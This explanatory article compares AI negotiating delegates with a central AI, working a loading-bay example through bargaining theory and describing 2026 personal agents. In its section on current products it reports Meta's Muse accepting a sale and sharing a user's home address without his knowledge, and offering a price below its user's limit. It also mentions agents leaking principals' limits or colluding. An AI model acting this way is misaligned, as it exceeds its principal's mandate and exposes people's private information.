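# AI delegates that negotiate for different stakeholders: an alternative to one central AI

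## What does it mean to give each party its own AI negotiator?

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates for one person or organisation and may also have the authority to close the deal. An agent is a program, now usually a large language model with tools, that can send a message, fill in a form or pay a bill as well as answer questions. When several parties depend on the same thing, such as a delivery bay, a meeting room or a hospital scanner, each can send a delegate to bargain over who gets what. The obvious alternative is a central AI that collects everyone's information and decides for all of them.

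A delegate acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The term comes from the law of agency, in which estate agents and auctioneers also act for principals. The principal gives the delegate a mandate, which sets out its goals, limits and powers. For example, the mandate "Get us an earlier delivery slot, pay no more than £10 for it, and check with us before agreeing" contains a goal, a limit and a restriction on the delegate's powers.

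A stakeholder is anyone the outcome affects, whether or not they have a delegate. If two businesses agree to move a delivery to the early morning, the driver who has to get up at five and the neighbour the lorry wakes are both stakeholders, even if only the businesses have delegates.

The delegates negotiate within a shared service ecosystem, which is a set of services or resources that independent parties use and supply under some common rules. The parties' independence matters because delegates would have little to negotiate about if one manager could tell every party what to do.

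### A loading bay with three users

Suppose a parcel firm, a café and a clinic share a loading bay that takes one vehicle at a time. The bay has three morning slots, at 8, 9 and 10 o'clock, and each business needs one of them. The parcel firm wants its vans out early, the café wants its milk before the breakfast trade, and the clinic doesn't much mind when its supplies arrive.

| | Value of 8 | Value of 9 | Value of 10 | Present booking |
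|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel firm | £60 | £40 | £10 | 8 |
| Café | £50 | £20 | £10 | 9 |
| Clinic | £30 | £30 | £20 | 10 |

Under the present bookings the parcel firm gets £60 of value, the café £20 and the clinic £20, which makes £100 in all.

Those three figures are also the disagreement outcome, which is what each party gets if the delegates make no deal and the bookings stand. This fallback affects how the parties negotiate. If the bay's owner cancelled every booking whenever talks failed, the disagreement outcome would be zero for everyone, and the parcel firm could no longer keep its 8 o'clock slot by refusing a deal.

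A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. The clinic has the 10 o'clock slot, which is worth £20 to it, but would prefer the 9 o'clock slot, which is worth £30, so it would pay up to £10 to move. The café has the 9 o'clock slot, which is worth £20 to it, and the 10 o'clock slot is worth only £10, so it would want at least £10 in compensation for moving. Each business knows its own figure and has a reason to keep it private, because a clinic that admits it would pay £10 will probably end up paying that much.

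Surplus is the total gain of the parties to a deal over the disagreement outcome. A swap between the clinic and the café produces no surplus, because the clinic gains £10 of value and the café loses £10. A payment between them would only move money from one to the other, so even skilful negotiation could not produce a gain to share. Other rearrangements of the bay, including ones that involve all three businesses, may yield more than £100 or much less, but none of the three can tell which from its own row of the table.

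### Designs that look similar

With a central AI, all three businesses would give their figures to a system run by the bay's owner, which would assign the slots. It might do this very well, but the café would have to accept whatever slot it got. With delegates, each business keeps its figures private, and a slot changes hands only if the business holding it agrees. That privacy and that right to refuse are much of the case for delegates.

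A mediator is a neutral party that delegates can use to help them reach agreement. It doesn't replace them and cannot impose terms. At the loading bay, a mediating AI could take each business's figures in confidence and suggest a rearrangement that all three might like, and any of them could turn it down.

An arbiter goes further and applies fixed rules to decide whether a deal is made, and on what terms. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes one that the IT company built for a demonstration, in which a traveller's personal agent books a room from a hotel's agent. The traveller has a maximum price and the hotel a minimum, and neither wants to reveal that limit to the other. The arbiter, which is deterministic code with no language model, takes the traveller's limits and a sealed bid from the hotel and works out whether they are compatible.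 The traveller must still approve the result before any money moves. Cognizant chose this arrangement because an agent built on a language model might leak its principal's limit, accept a bad price or concede more than it is authorised to.

People most easily confuse delegates with teams of agents that all serve one owner. Such teams are already common. *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), an Exame article on whether AI agents can talk to one another, describes an experimental feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in which several agents exchange messages directly and share a task list. The agents can disagree about how to write a piece of software, but they have no separate interests, and none of them would be worse off if another got its way. They have no reservation value to hide from each other, and if they get stuck, the owner can decide.

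Mihaela van der Schaar, who runs a machine-learning laboratory, makes much the same distinction in *The Agent Network*. She describes most multi-agent systems as language models with rigid roles inside one closed framework. She proposes instead a common network in which agents that belong to individuals, companies and public institutions find one another, negotiate and trade services. The network would supply protocols for finding partners, bargaining, carrying out the work and settling disputes. All learning and strategy would stay with the agents and their owners, which keeps the network from becoming a central AI. The distinction is less clear inside large organisations. Van der Schaar expects the agents of different departments to negotiate too, each with its own objectives under one corporate strategy. It's not obvious whether a sales department's agent and a warehouse's agent are two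 delegates or two members of a team, but it seems reasonable to call them a team if someone above them can overrule both.

Three copies of the same language model can be three delegates, provided that each has its own principal, mandate and private information. A central AI may also consist of fifty agents, so you can't tell the two arrangements apart by counting programs.

### Where the idea comes from

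Programs that bargain for their users have existed for about thirty years. In 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab described Kasbah, an online marketplace in which a seller gave a selling agent an asking price, a lowest acceptable price and a date to sell by. The agent then carried out a strategy chosen entirely by the user, looking for buying agents and lowering its price as the date came closer.

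The assistants that reached ordinary consumers in the 2010s were less ambitious. Amazon, Apple and Google all promoted software that would hail a car or order a takeaway, but it was so slow and clunky that people found it easier to do these tasks themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*.

Researchers who worried about the long-term risks of AI often imagined a single, enormously capable agent with goals of its own. In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a different model called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, general capability comes from a growing collection of services, each of which completes a bounded task in a bounded time. One service translates, another designs a circuit, and others help develop new services. Together they could do whatever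 a superintelligent agent could do, without any of them pursuing long-range goals in the world.

In late 2020 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research programmes, objected that this picture neglects "delegated agents", meaning agents designed to act on a person's behalf. Ellen argued that the more closely a company fits a service to one customer's needs, the more that customer's copy will resemble an agent acting for the customer. Companies have reason to sell more personal services because customers want them, and companies keep getting better at processing the information needed to provide them. Other things being equal, services therefore tend to become more like agents. Ellen's example was Asana, a task-management platform that its maker was turning into an assistant able to allocate work within a team. Ellen was interested in negotiation agents as a clean, simple model for studying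 how people delegate decisions when many parties are involved.

Ellen presented all this as speculation, and a fair amount of Drexler's picture is consistent with the argument. A personal assistant may still consist of bounded tasks. But a list of services doesn't show whom each one represents, which customers will ask once two of them want the same delivery slot.

Ellen also thought the drift might stall in some places. A broadband or cloud-computing utility gains little from tailoring its product to each customer. Companies like Google and Facebook get their revenue from third parties, so they would struggle to earn the trust a delegate needs. Ellen imagined the first customers as wealthy, technically minded people who paid a monthly fee. These expectations have proved only partly right, because the most popular personal agent of 2026 is free for most users and comes from Facebook's owner.

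### What people can use at the end of 2026

Meta released that agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. OpenAI followed three weeks later with its own always-on agents, Dots. By the time Muse reached Britain in November, people in the United States and Canada had downloaded it 11 million times, according to The Week's *Muse*. Dots initially cost $100 a month or more, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to its ordinary Plus subscription worldwide, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The startup Instinct sells a rival, and Anthropic is testing one called Duet.

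Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots run on their own computers in the cloud, keep working when the user is away, and act through accounts the user connects, such as email, calendars and shops. Setting one up amounts to writing a mandate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) tell users to give the Dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it may do on its own. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with its user before a sensitive action such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a separate "Sentinel" agent on the same machine must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. However, Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that one of Muse's default permission options prompts the user for only some actions.

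These agents mostly search, book and buy. OpenAI's examples for Dots include looking for a better deal when an internet bill jumps, watching for flats within a budget, and starting a refund request, once the user approves, when a shop drops the price of a television the user has just bought. A Dot could do most of these useful tasks without making a counter-offer.

Meta advertises more. Its launch statement lists negotiation among Muse's abilities and promises users a higher price for their car and a lower bill. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* reports that the agent can phone American businesses and speak to whoever answers, for instance to get quotes from contractors. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes Muse offering to ring an internet provider and ask for the retention team, whose job is to stop customers leaving.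 This is real bargaining, and it makes sense in terms of the loading bay example, because a customer who might leave has a better disagreement outcome than one who will certainly stay. In these cases, however, the other side is usually a human.

One such deal went wrong because the mandate gave the delegate more power than the principal realized. In late September Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Muse accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent an automated message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew nothing about this. According to Mediafax's Romanian account, *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, Robb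 had given Muse an "always allow" permission for his Marketplace profile, where his address was already on file. He had assumed that it would still ask before accepting offers or sharing personal details. In another case that Mediafax mentions, the mandate was clear, but Muse proposed a price $100 below the reservation value its user had set. Meta acknowledged the error.

Dealings between agents are at an earlier stage. In October Meta and the customer-service company Sierra presented the Personal Agent Protocol, a proposed standard for how a personal agent identifies itself to a business. The customer decides what the agent may see and change, and the company sets its own limits. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* explains that the company can respond through its website, a software interface or its own agent. In a live demonstration, Muse connected to the AI agent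 of Rocket, an American mortgage lender, and obtained a preapproval letter for a Rocket executive within moments, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. Muse was applying for the letter, not negotiating terms. The protocol is still in development, and some businesses don't want personal agents on their sites. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September.

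Even less exists to connect the agents of two private individuals. OpenAI's Samir Ahmed, who leads the technical work on Dots, told reporters on 1 December that the company would like Dots to communicate with one another but was not actively working on it. Meta's protocol connects a person's agent to a business, which Exame points out is different from connecting one person's Muse to another's. Enthusiasts can connect agents by hand. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes a dinner for technology founders and investors in New York where 14 of the guests' agents met in an online chatroom, introduced themselves and offered one another favours. Some of the agents misunderstood the opening prompt, and none of them bargained because they had nothing to divide.

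So nobody can yet buy the three off-the-shelf agents that the loading bay would need to settle a conflict among its three principals. The closest examples are experiments. In Anthropic's Project Deal, which Exame also describes, agents for 69 employees bought and sold second-hand goods, from snowboards to ping-pong balls, in Slack channels. Each employee first told an agent what to buy or sell and at what prices, and the agents then posted offers and counter-offers without checking back on every decision. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees handed over the actual goods. The employees were all volunteers from one company, which had written the rules and given each of them $100 to spend.

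## Why use many delegates instead of one central AI?

A central AI could settle the loading bay question almost instantly by using the nine figures in the table to calculate the total for each possible arrangement and picking the highest. Negotiation among three delegates takes longer and may fail, so the case for it must rest on other grounds. People who favour delegates usually draw on older ideas about who knows what, what people can settle by bargaining, and who should hold power.

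### Knowledge that stays with the people who use it

The argument about knowledge comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against the central planning of whole economies. If a planner had all the relevant information, Hayek wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. No planner has it, because much of what matters is knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to leave half empty. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

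The person on the spot also needs some information about everyone else, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users cut back, without having to learn whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The 8 o'clock slot has no market price, but offers between the three businesses could partly serve the same purpose. A café can show that the slot matters to it by raising its offer, without explaining its breakfast trade.

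Hayek's argument is weaker against a central AI than it was against a ministry working from statistics. On most days the clinic's supplies can arrive at any time, but its manager may learn at seven in the morning that today's vaccines must go straight into the fridge. If the manager passed this on, a central AI could revise the delivery schedule within minutes.

In the economic model in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), AI turns know-how that only local managers had into something headquarters can own, and lets headquarters process far more of it. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. At a September 2025 workshop, they presented the work starting from the principle that an organisation should keep knowledge and decisions in the same place. Hayek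 thought local knowledge couldn't be moved, so decisions had to be made locally. If AI can move that knowledge to headquarters, the same principle may favour making decisions there.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also transfer knowledge from the centre to individuals. A restaurant chain's headquarters has tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and a restaurant owner with a good enough AI might acquire it and stop needing the headquarters. Goldfarb also expects AI to give individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have, if it spreads widely and several developers keep competing.

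I doubt this dispute decides the choice between delegates and a central AI, because a delegate doesn't start out knowing what the café knows either. Whatever the café can tell its own delegate, it could in principle tell a central AI. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of the economics of AI agents, point out that people can't fully state their preferences and that an agent may misread what they do state. Better models reduce the misreading, but under either design people may still not know or be able to say what they want. The designs differ in what the café is willing to tell the AI, which depends on who will see the information and what they might do with it. A delegate that has read the café's email for a year may know a great deal, but the café gave it that access because the delegate works for the café.

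### Bargaining in place of a planner

Economists once assumed that when people who share a resource get in one another's way, an authority should tax or restrain whoever causes the harm. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase objected that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Stopping a confectioner's noisy machinery helps the doctor next door but hurts the confectioner, so the question is which harm is worse. Coase showed that the two neighbours would arrive at the less harmful outcome themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

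Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs $3 in compensation. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. The steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd. Economists later named this result the Coase theorem.

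Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. Real parties have to find each other, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When these transaction costs exceed the gain from a deal, the deal doesn't happen, and whoever started with the right keeps it.

Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI delegates could remove most of these costs. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery lorry's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The residents' agents quote a fee for diesel fumes, and the lorry's agent compares it with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest road to hospital, the agents waive the fee. A council couldn't write a rule that detailed, and people wouldn't haggle over a few pence of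 pollution themselves. Krier also expects agents to help people who are now too scattered to bargain. The agents of 10,000 residents could agree on a joint price for a factory's extra emissions as soon as the factory proposed them.

Krier would have delegates use paid bargaining for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But the essay departs from this division in its own example about neighbourhood character, where a developer buys the consent of every homeowner. Someone would have to decide which disputes are settled by money and which by votes, and that decision could matter more than any of the bargaining.

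Shahidi and colleagues expect large savings too, but they also expect congestion. People send more applications when applying takes no effort. Many employers already report several times as many job applications as in earlier years, and a tailored cover letter no longer shows that the applicant cares about the job. Agents can also keep haggling long after a person would have settled, because haggling uses computing power rather than a person's time.

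Coase's paper gives delegates less support than its reputation suggests. Coase compared bargaining with other arrangements that also have costs. The owner of a large tract of land can rearrange its uses by administrative decision instead of bargaining, and a firm can do the same with its departments. A government can regulate, which Coase thought especially likely to help when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people. AI lowers the cost of both bargaining and administration, so the bay's owner can't choose between them based only on the fall in transaction costs.

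### Privacy and divided power

A central AI might know everything it needs and still be bad to depend on. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), contrasts "an all-powerful, all-knowing AI" with a world of AI agents that faithfully represent their users and hold their private information. ARIA is concerned that if two people's agents can deal only through one company's platform, that company controls identity, rules and fees, and can see everything.

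ARIA wants to fund open tools that let agents find each other, negotiate and verify promises directly. Some would use cryptography. For example, a lender's agent could prove that it had deleted a borrower's financial history after deciding on a loan, and a patient could let a researcher verify one fact about a health record without handing over the record. ARIA acknowledges that the strongest techniques are still impractical for many purposes, while secure hardware works today but gives weaker guarantees. It also lists dangers in its plan, including agents leaking information or using cryptography to collude against people.

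Using many delegates divides power only if the delegates are independent of one another. If the parcel firm, the café and the clinic all use Muse, one company's computers hold all three reservation values. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A borrowed agent may work better on the platform's site, but it may steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. If all three businesses borrowed agents from the bay's owner, this could give the owner nearly as much control as a central AI would.

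Krier adds that a badly designed central system would fail everyone at once, whereas millions of separate agents amount to a huge parallel experiment. That advantage also shrinks if most of the agents run on the same model.

### The central AI at its best

Suppose the bay's owner runs a central AI competently and all three businesses report their true values. There are six ways to assign the slots.

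| Parcel firm | Café | Clinic | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 10 | £100 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | £100 |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | £110 |
| 9 | 10 | 8 | £80 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | £90 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | £60 |

The central AI gives the café 8 o'clock, the parcel firm 9 o'clock and the clinic 10 o'clock. This arrangement is worth £110, which is £10 more than the present bookings. Delegates could reach the same arrangement by negotiating a swap, but they would have to discover it.

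The parcel firm prefers 8 o'clock and can get it by lying. If it reports a value of £80 for that slot instead of £60, both arrangements that give it 8 o'clock appear to be worth £120. The AI picks one of them, and the true total falls to £100.

One remedy from economics is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, in which each party pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Without the parcel firm, the café would take 8 o'clock and the clinic 9 o'clock, for a total of £80. With the firm, they get £50 and £20, a total of £70, so the firm pays £10. Without the café, the other two would get £90 between them, and with it they get £60, so the café pays £30. The clinic pays nothing, because the others get £90 with or without it.

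If the parcel firm reports honestly, it now gets a slot worth £40, pays £10 and keeps £30. If it reports £80, it gets the slot worth £60, but the other two get £40 of value instead of the £80 they could have had without it, so it pays £40 and keeps £20. Its report affects which slot it gets but not the price of any slot, so it can't do better than tell the truth, whatever the others report.

That is a good answer to the objection that people will lie to a central AI. But the operator still has to see every value, and the users have to trust the operator. An owner who learns that 8 o'clock is worth £50 to the café can use that figure when the café renews its lease. No business can check the calculation without seeing the others' figures.

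The operator collects the payments, which total £40. The café and the clinic each end up with £20, the same as now, while the parcel firm drops from £60 to £30. If the firm has a right to its 8 o'clock slot, it will refuse to join. The operator could offer it a fixed £30 in compensation and still keep £10, but it doesn't know the right amount in advance, and the firm has an incentive to exaggerate if asked.

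### Deals that private information prevents

Delegates face a version of the same problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller with one object and a possible buyer. Each knows their own value for the object but has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two values are independent, and their ranges are continuous and overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Either side can walk away, and no outsider subsidises them. The paper proves that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

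The proof covers every procedure, including ones that nobody has invented, because of the revelation principle. For any form of haggling in which both sides play as well as they can, they could instead report their true values to a machine that works out how each would have haggled and carries out the result. Neither could gain by lying to the machine, since a useful lie would mean that they could have haggled better. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which both sides report honestly. To keep the buyer from understating and the seller from overstating, such a procedure must let each profit from honesty. If every worthwhile trade is to go ahead, those profits add up to more than the trades produce.

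Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be £16.67 per pair, including pairs with no worthwhile trade. The best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25. In units of £100, its average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, where d is the difference between the values. This is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place, so the parties get 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. Nearly half of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

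One simple procedure achieves this maximum. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at £50 asks for about £58 and a buyer who values it at £70 offers £55, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them £20 in total. More skilful delegates wouldn't fix this, because each side is already doing the best it can for itself. ARIA hopes that agents able to inspect one another's code will make new kinds of agreement possible. Inspection might show the limit in the café's mandate, but the café could have written in a false limit.

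The theorem depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Trade also approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, according to research reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*. AI agents can enlarge a market by searching among far more partners than a person could, but they can't do this for the loading bay, which has only three users.

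Ownership also matters. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, considers two owners who each hold a different asset, so each is both a buyer and a seller. This makes it expensive to persuade both to take part, and Figueroa finds that trade yields enough to cover the expense only when the assets are complements, meaning they are worth more together than apart. Loading slots aren't complements, because each business needs only one. Figueroa's model has two traders and the bay has three, but it suggests the bay is unlikely to be an easy case.

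A central AI faces the same limit if its users can opt out. It can do better only if its owner subsidises the users or can force an arrangement on people it would leave worse off. Giving people the right to refuse means that some good rearrangements won't happen.

A profit-seeking middleman makes the loss larger. In the £0 to £100 example, a broker who controls the only way to trade earns most by allowing a deal only when the values differ by at least £50. This cuts total gains to half the possible amount. A company that ran the only platform where delegates could meet would have the same incentive, which is a good reason to take ARIA's worry about platforms seriously.

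### Holdouts, starting rights and wealth

Private values make agreement even harder when a deal needs many people's consent. If a developer needs every homeowner on a street to agree, each can hold out for a large share of the gain. The explainer *Myerson & Satterthwaite (1983)* cites work by Scott Duke Kominers and Glen Weyl that extends the theorem's impossibility result to buyers who must assemble land or radio spectrum from many sellers.

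Krier's first remedy is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. Krier argues that overstating an entry won't raise the owner's own payment and may prevent the deal. That seems right for most members but wrong for the one most likely to hold out. If everyone must consent and everyone gets the same price, the highest entry sets that price. Suppose nine owners would accept £5,000 and the tenth wants £20,000. If the tenth enters £30,000 and the developer can afford it, the tenth gets £10,000 more by lying. The club could remove this incentive by setting the price without using the entries, but the price would then sometimes be too low for the tenth owner, and a worthwhile project would be lost.

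Krier suggests charging people who persistently name absurd prices a fee similar to a Harberger tax, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of whatever value they claim. Someone who says a house is worth $10 million in order to block a building would pay tax on $10 million. Krier would also require a coalition that vetoes a project to compensate the people who lose out, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. These charges would probably discourage bluffing, but they would also make people pay to refuse, which is hardest on someone with a deep attachment to a home and not much money. Krier says such institutions can be voluntary, but a determined holdout has little reason to join one.

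Bargaining also has to start from some allocation of rights. The parcel firm holds the 8 o'clock booking, so the café must pay for a slot it could have had for nothing if it had held the booking from the start. Krier accepts that agents can't settle whether people begin with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier would start from the rights courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics. People often demand more to give something up than they would have paid for it, so the first allocation tends to stick even when bargaining is easy. Krier leaves open whether a delegate should correct or respect this habit.

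What a stakeholder would pay depends partly on its wealth. The clinic would pay £30 for the slot, but a clinic with a smaller budget might offer less for a slot that mattered more to its patients. Krier mentions a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. To keep poorer people from being outmatched, Krier proposes publicly funded agents, similar to public defenders, or a basic allowance of computing power for everyone. This would give poor people better negotiators but no more money. A central AI that maximised total value in pounds would have the same bias, although its owner could instruct it to give the clinic's patients extra weight. With delegates, someone would have to redistribute money beforehand or put the question to a vote.

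### Promises that nobody can enforce

Bargains depend on enforcement. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002), Daron Acemoglu asked why rulers whose policies make a country poorer don't agree with its citizens to adopt better policies in return for a share of the gains. His answer is that the state enforces contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. Rulers who stay in power can break their promise later, and if they give up power, they can't make the citizens keep paying. Reputation helps somewhat, because the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more of these than others.

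Krier replies that public records of agents' agreements would make breaking a promise more politically damaging, and that automated audits could expose corruption. These measures would help citizens notice a betrayal, but the problem Acemoglu raises is that citizens can't do much about one. Public records are also hard to reconcile with the privacy that delegates are supposed to protect.

The owner of the loading bay has some of the ruler's power. After watching the delegates trade slots for a month, the owner might realise how much the 8 o'clock slot is worth and start charging for it. The three businesses are in a better position than Acemoglu's citizens because they can ask for a lease that a court will enforce. They would need such a lease at least as much with a central AI, which would give the owner their figures on the first day.

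### Combining the two designs

AI agents can greatly reduce the transaction costs Coase listed by finding partners, exchanging offers and drafting contracts, although someone may still have to check that the terms were met. Agents can't make their principals honest about their private values, decide who starts with which rights, or hold an owner to rules that the owner can change. Most serious proposals therefore give some of the work to a central institution.

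In Krier's version, agents handle everyday conflicts and the state becomes a "framework guarantor" that defines rights, enforces contracts and forbids things that should never be for sale. Krier says nobody should bargain, for example, with someone who intends to release a pathogen. Goldfarb points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify as existing commercial examples of such a mixture. They provide shared tools for payments and logistics, while the many small sellers who use them make their own business decisions.

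Shahidi and colleagues describe a closer combination of delegates and a central system, in which agents supply the preferences and a central procedure makes the match. Their example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job seeker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice until the applications stop. In the final match, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got, and job seekers can't gain by misstating their preferences. Shahidi and colleagues think few markets use the method because people find it too hard to rank all the options. Agents could do the ranking for them. In one study they cite, crowd workers described the tasks they liked, and a language model used the descriptions to rank a large set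 of tasks more accurately than people ranked a smaller one.

The loading bay could work similarly, with each delegate submitting its figures to a fixed calculation. If the software could compute on encrypted figures, as ARIA hopes, the owner would see the slots and payments without seeing the full table of values. That would remove much of the objection to a central operator. But encryption wouldn't persuade the parcel firm to exchange a £60 slot for a result worth £30. Its delegate would still have to negotiate an offer the firm was willing to accept.

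## How do delegates reach an agreement, step by step?

In the best loading bay schedule, the clinic keeps its 10 o'clock slot and the café and the parcel firm swap theirs, so only two of the three delegates have to agree. Those two each need a mandate from their principal. They then have to find each other, exchange offers, commit to a deal, carry it out and keep a record that both sides can check later.

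### Mandates and partners

The café gains £30 by moving from 9 o'clock to 8, because the value of its slot rises from £20 to £50. The parcel firm loses £20 by moving the other way. The café's mandate might therefore be: "Get us the 8 o'clock slot tomorrow. Offer our 9 o'clock slot for it, plus up to £30, and settle by six this evening." The parcel firm's mandate lets its delegate accept the exchange for £20 or more. Neither delegate can see the other's mandate or check whether the figures in it are true.

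At first the café's delegate may not know who would give up an early slot. The classic way to find out is the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith introduced in 1980. One agent, the manager, announces a task. The others send a proposal or decline, the manager accepts the proposal it ranks highest, and the winning agent reports back when the task is done. At the bay, the café's delegate would announce a request for a slot before 9 o'clock. The clinic's delegate would decline because it can only offer 10 o'clock, and the parcel firm's delegate might propose an exchange for £28.

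Smith's original example was a network of sensors, whose agents shared one aim and had no reason to lie about what they could do. When agents are rivals, the protocol works much like a sealed auction. An auction helps a buyer with many possible suppliers. But only the parcel firm has the 8 o'clock slot, so the café's delegate will have to bargain because no competing bid will bring the price down.

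### Offers and concessions

Any price from £20 to £30 leaves both businesses at least as well off as they are now. The surplus is £10 at every price in that range, so the price only determines how they divide it.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement outcome. If the café pays a price p, the product is (30 − p) × (p − 20). It is 16 at £22 and reaches its maximum of 25 at £25, where each side gains £5. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions: no other outcome would benefit one side without hurting the other, identical parties are treated alike, the result doesn't depend on the units each side uses to measure its gains, and removing options the rule wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result.

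Nash's formula gives a price but not a procedure for reaching it. In the alternating-offers procedure, one side proposes a price and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what rational bargainers would do if delay made a deal worth less to them and they knew each other's position. Suppose every extra round takes 10% off what a deal is worth to either side. If the café goes first, it should claim about 53% of the surplus by offering £24.74. The parcel firm should accept at once, because it would lose more by waiting than it could gain from a better price. As the loss per round shrinks, the price approaches Nash's £25. If the parcel firm loses only 5% a round while the café still loses 10%, the café has to offer £26.55.

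Rubinstein's bargainers agree on the first offer because neither side has private information. When each side's limit is private, a side may reject an offer to show that it can wait, so talks take longer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested language models in supply-chain bargaining and found that they reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a benchmark from economic theory.

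In a third procedure, monotonic concession, both sides state a price in every round. Each may repeat its last price or move towards the other's, but neither may move back, and the talks fail if both repeat their last price. These rules don't determine which side should concede. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested that it should be the side with more to lose from a breakdown, since the other can hold out. Each side's result under his rule is what it would lose by accepting the other's price, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. The side with the lower result concedes just enough to make the other side's result the lower one.

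Suppose the café opens at £21 and the parcel firm at £28. The café would gain £9 at its own price and £2 at the firm's, so it would lose £7 by accepting the firm's price and £9 if the talks broke down. Its willingness to risk a breakdown is the ratio of these losses, 7/9, or 0.78. The parcel firm would gain £8 at its own price and £1 at the café's, so its ratio is 7/8, or 0.88. The café concedes because its ratio is lower. An offer of £22 would only make the two ratios equal, so in whole pounds it has to offer £23.

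| Café offers | Parcel firm asks | Café's willingness to risk a breakdown | Parcel firm's willingness | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £21 | £28 | 0.78 | 0.88 | Café |
| £23 | £28 | 0.71 | 0.63 | Parcel firm |
| £23 | £26 | 0.43 | 0.50 | Café |
| £25 | £26 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Parcel firm |
| £25 | £25 | | | Deal |

The delegates finish at Nash's price because Zeuthen's comparison can be rearranged into a comparison of Nash products. The side whose proposal has the smaller product concedes. The opening prices of £21 and £28 have products of 9 and 16. The concessions that follow have products of 21, 24 and 25, and 25 is the highest product any price can give.

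However, each delegate can do this arithmetic only if it knows both sides' gains. The café's delegate would have to take the parcel firm's word that its limit was £20. If the firm claimed a limit of £26, the same rule would give £28.

### What a leak or a long negotiation costs

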